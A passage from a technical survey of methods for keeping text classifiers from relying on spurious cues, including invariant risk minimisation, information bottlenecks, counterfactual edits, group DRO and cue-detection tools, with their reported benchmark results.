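The results on the digits match the theory's predictions. On the photographs, the bottleneck did better alone than with the invariance penalty. Ahuja and colleagues think better tuning could correct this, but engineers would have to do that tuning without knowing which kind of dataset they have.

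### Cues that no environment contradicts

Even the combination fails if the cue predicts the label perfectly in every training environment. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) gives an example in which the first environment contains only one label, the second contains only the other, and the cue has a different fixed value in each. This would happen if one source supplied only contradictions, all with negations, and the other supplied only non-contradictions, none with negations.

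In their second example, both labels occur in both environments. The cue is −1 or +1 in the first environment and −0.5 or +0.5 in the second, and its sign always matches the label. The sign therefore satisfies the invariance constraint, even though the cue's size varies between environments. The bottleneck selects the sign because it takes 1 bit, while the content feature, which has six equally common values, takes 2.58 bits. When the signs reverse in the test data, every prediction is wrong.

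Deng and Jia prove that the combined method fails whenever a linear boundary on the cue separates the labels across all training environments and the cue has lower entropy than the content. A single cue that matches the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another does not separate the labels, but many weak cues together might, because a classifier with many inputs and few environments can often find a combination that separates them perfectly.

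One remedy is to have a person check whether the cues a classifier uses affect the correct label. The program first trains a classifier with a bottleneck and identifies which directions of the input the classifier uses. It then makes two copies of one training example, setting those directions to a large negative value in one and a large positive value in the other. A person labels both copies. If the labels are the same, the directions do not affect the answer, so the program deletes them and trains again on what remains. This can work with a single environment because the person's labels provide the information that would otherwise come from other environments.

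On coloured digits with noisy labels, ordinary training reached 9.9% accuracy after the colours reversed, IRM 20.4%, IRM with a bottleneck 43.8%, and the new method 60.0%. Ahuja and colleagues got 67% from IRM on a very similar dataset, so the result seems to depend heavily on how researchers train the network. The new method would also be hard to apply to text, because moving a sentence vector far along one direction does not produce a sentence that anyone can label.

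### Invariance in text classification

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tests IRMv1 on text in a deliberately simple setting. The researchers froze DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, and trained only a linear classifier on its sentence vectors. They created cues in three ways:

- They inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the", matching the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
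- They let a hidden variable influence both the label and the cue.
- They selected examples so that a property of the text, such as its length, lined up with the label.

In the test data they reversed the cue. The table shows accuracy there with ordinary training and then with IRM.

| Origin of the cue | Helpfulness of book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted according to the label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
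| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection of examples | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

The gains range from 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, IRM lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points, as expected when a model stops using useful evidence. IRM had no advantage when the cue was equally strong in both environments. A small difference in strength was often enough to help, and larger differences generally helped more.

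The experiments with inserted words and with selection also used incorrect training labels, which make the content less reliable. For inserted words in book reviews, raising the share of incorrect labels from zero to a quarter cut ordinary training's accuracy from 41% to 6%, while IRM's stayed at about 67%. For news topics with no incorrect labels, ordinary training reached 80.7% and IRM reached 73.3% at the chosen λ. This fits the toy calculation, in which IRMv1 failed to remove the cue when the content was reliable.

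Those figures come from the search for λ, which the researchers chose by its accuracy on data with the cue reversed. Nobody would have such data in a real application. In the search, ordinary training did better than IRM in all 12 settings with a hidden common cause, although the paper states that IRM consistently did better. The search averaged over different cue strengths, which may explain the conflict with the main results.

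One of two further experiments with more realistic cues used *Bias in Bios*, a collection of biographies. The task was to tell a typically male profession from a typically female one. Gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, and the researchers reversed the link in the test data. Over ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. The gain was larger for similar professions, which are harder to tell apart from the rest of the biography. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still no better than guessing.

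The other experiment added actors' names to film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. With ordinary training, accuracy was 87.0% when the name agreed with the review and 57.4% when it did not. With IRM at λ = 100, these accuracies were 72.6% and 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weaker penalty (λ = 10) slightly raised overall accuracy but reduced reliance on names much less. DistilBERT may already associate the names with praise or criticism. If so, a linear classifier cannot discard the names without also losing some information about sentiment.

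In all these experiments, the researchers built the environments to expose the cue. The paper also reviews earlier work on natural environments, which had less encouraging results. IRM showed no consistent advantage on WILDS, a benchmark of real shifts between data sources. It helped little when researchers treated the genres of MultiNLI as environments, and more when they made the environments differ in a known bias. Presumably the genres shared the crowd workers' habits, so the link between negation and contradiction was too stable across genres for IRM to identify it as spurious.

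Natural environments can also differ in ways that make good features look unstable. If half the pairs in one source are contradictions but only a third of those in another, a prediction of "contradiction" from F is right 95% of the time in the first and 90% in the second, although the careful reader is equally skilled in both. IRM then penalises the content feature.

A fully fine-tuned language model can fit every training label with near certainty. Its loss is then almost zero in every environment, so IRMv1's penalty is also almost zero, whichever cue the model uses. Freezing DistilBERT made such a fit much less likely.

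### Counterfactual texts

Edited texts can break the link between cue and label within a single source. MINER did this by swapping names while keeping the label. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual-Enhanced Information Bottleneck for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, changed the label and tried to keep the cue. The task is to judge the opinion a review expresses about one aspect, such as the food or the service. In restaurant reviews, the phrase "never had" usually accompanies praise, so a classifier may treat the phrase itself as positive.

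For each review, they masked 30% to 80% of the words and had the language model T5 fill the gaps to express a different opinion. They then kept the version that a BERT classifier trained on the original reviews most confidently assigned to the new label. This selection step is a weak point, since a classifier that relies on shortcuts may assign higher confidence to edits in which the cues changed along with the opinion.

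During training, they paired each original review x with an edited review x̄ that had the same aspect and label but came from a review with a different opinion. With z and z̄ as the two representations, the loss is

−(1 − α) I(z;y) − α I(z̄;y) + β[I(x;z) + I(x̄;z̄)]

The first two terms reward label information in the original and the edited review, and α sets their relative weight. Chang and colleagues set α between 0.5 and 1, so in this idealised form the edited reviews count at least as much as the originals.

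The method removes the noise from the encoder and replaces I(x;z) in the compression term with the squared length of z. Without noise, shrinking a vector destroys no information, so the term is an ordinary penalty on large values, despite its name.

Chang and colleagues tested the model on reviews altered to reverse the opinion about the chosen aspect, reverse opinions about other aspects, or add new aspects with the opposite opinion. On restaurant reviews, the model's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 80.0%, while plain BERT's fell from 84.1% to 57.8%. On laptop reviews, the model's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 69.2%. One competing model's accuracy fell slightly less but still ended lower.

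The ablations cover only the unaltered test sets, so they do not show which part of the method makes the model robust. They do show that the way the model uses the edited texts matters. Simply adding the edited laptop reviews to the training data gave 77.4%, about the same as plain BERT's 77.6%, while the full method gave 82.9%.

### Group labels

If someone has marked which examples contain the cue, engineers can use group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which sorts the training data by cue and label and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. This brings the training data closer to the ideal distribution, in which cue and label are independent.

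Zhou and colleagues show that this can be impossible if the groups are badly drawn. In their example, a cue S and a label Y are each 0 or 1. In the first group, every example with S = 1 has Y = 1, and examples with S = 0 are evenly split. In the second, every example with S = 0 has Y = 0, and examples with S = 1 are evenly split. If the first group has weight q, then

P(Y=1|S=1) = ½ + ½q

P(Y=1|S=0) = ½q

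The difference is ½ for every value of q, because giving more weight to the second group weakens the link between S = 1 and Y = 1 but strengthens the link between S = 0 and Y = 0 by the same amount.

"Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift" builds a similar conflict into MultiNLI. One group combines contradictions containing "nobody" or "nothing" with non-contradictions containing "no" or "never". Another combines contradictions containing "no" or "never" with non-contradictions containing "nobody" or "nothing". The paper also tests toxicity detection on tweets grouped by the writer's predicted dialect, regardless of label. Its own method, GC-DRO, gives extra weight to high-loss groups and to high-loss examples within each group. The table shows the lowest accuracy among groups defined by cue and label.

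| Training method | MultiNLI | Toxic tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 34.3% |
| Group DRO, groups by cue and label | 77.9% | 56.0% |
| Group DRO, poor groups | 69.7% | 35.2% |
| GC-DRO, poor groups | 75.3% | 48.4% |

With poor groups, group DRO performed about as well as ordinary training. GC-DRO recovered much of the lost performance, though its average accuracy on the tweets was 72.0%, compared with 79.7% for ordinary training. It still needed good group labels, because Zhou and colleagues used the correct groups in the validation data to choose which version of each model to keep. High-loss examples can also be mislabelled, and giving those extra weight teaches the model errors.

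### Judgements about cues

To reduce the work of marking cues by hand, Ren and Xiong (2023), in *HuaSLIM*, compare the words a model attends to with those a reader would dwell on. They score how strongly each word t is associated with a label y by

p(t,y) log [p(y|t)/p(y)]

but calculate the probabilities from attention instead of word counts. One score uses the language model's attention and the other uses reading times. A word with a much higher score for the model than for readers counts as a shortcut. They then train a second copy of the model to be less confident on examples with many such words and to match the readers' attention.

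Ren and Xiong's method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 70.1% and on MultiNLI from 84.2% to 84.7%. When they left out the comparison with readers, which separates shortcuts from other predictive words, HANS accuracy was 66.3%, so that step seems to help. But HANS tests word overlap, and they acknowledge that their method identifies only individual words, so it is unclear why it helps on HANS.

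The reading times also came from EZ-Reader, a computer model of eye movements, not from people doing the task. Time spent on a word is a doubtful guide to its relevance, because readers pass quickly over short, common words such as "not", which can decide the label.

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's method, uses a language model to judge which surface patterns are not logically necessary for the task. The model is given unlabelled training examples and writes each such pattern as a line of code that returns true or false. UNMASK then keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. In a test that rewrites sentence pairs to remove a pattern, BERT relied on nine of the ten MultiNLI patterns and RoBERTa on six.

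The rewriting test also depends on a judgement, because a second language model decides whether the label is still correct. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 preserved the label. If the label is unchanged, a large drop in the classifier's probability means the classifier relied on the wording more than the task justifies. This is the idea behind counterfactual invariance.

On film reviews, the test found no reliance on any of the 13 word patterns it could check, although all of them predicted the label. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the test correctly avoids flagging words that express sentiment. But the test's design made this result very likely, because a rewrite that removes "excellent" but keeps the review positive will probably use another word of praise, and the classifier can respond to that instead.

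Because the patterns are code, the program can run them on the whole training set to create groups without human labels. On CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of identities such as religion correlate with toxicity, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 59.0% with ordinary training. Retraining the final layer on these groups raised it to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work with hand-labelled groups. With a different correction method, groups based on single words outperformed UNMASK's (69.3% versus 66.0%), so finding the cues did not show how best to remove them. The program cannot find cues such as topic or writing style, which are hard to express as a line of code.
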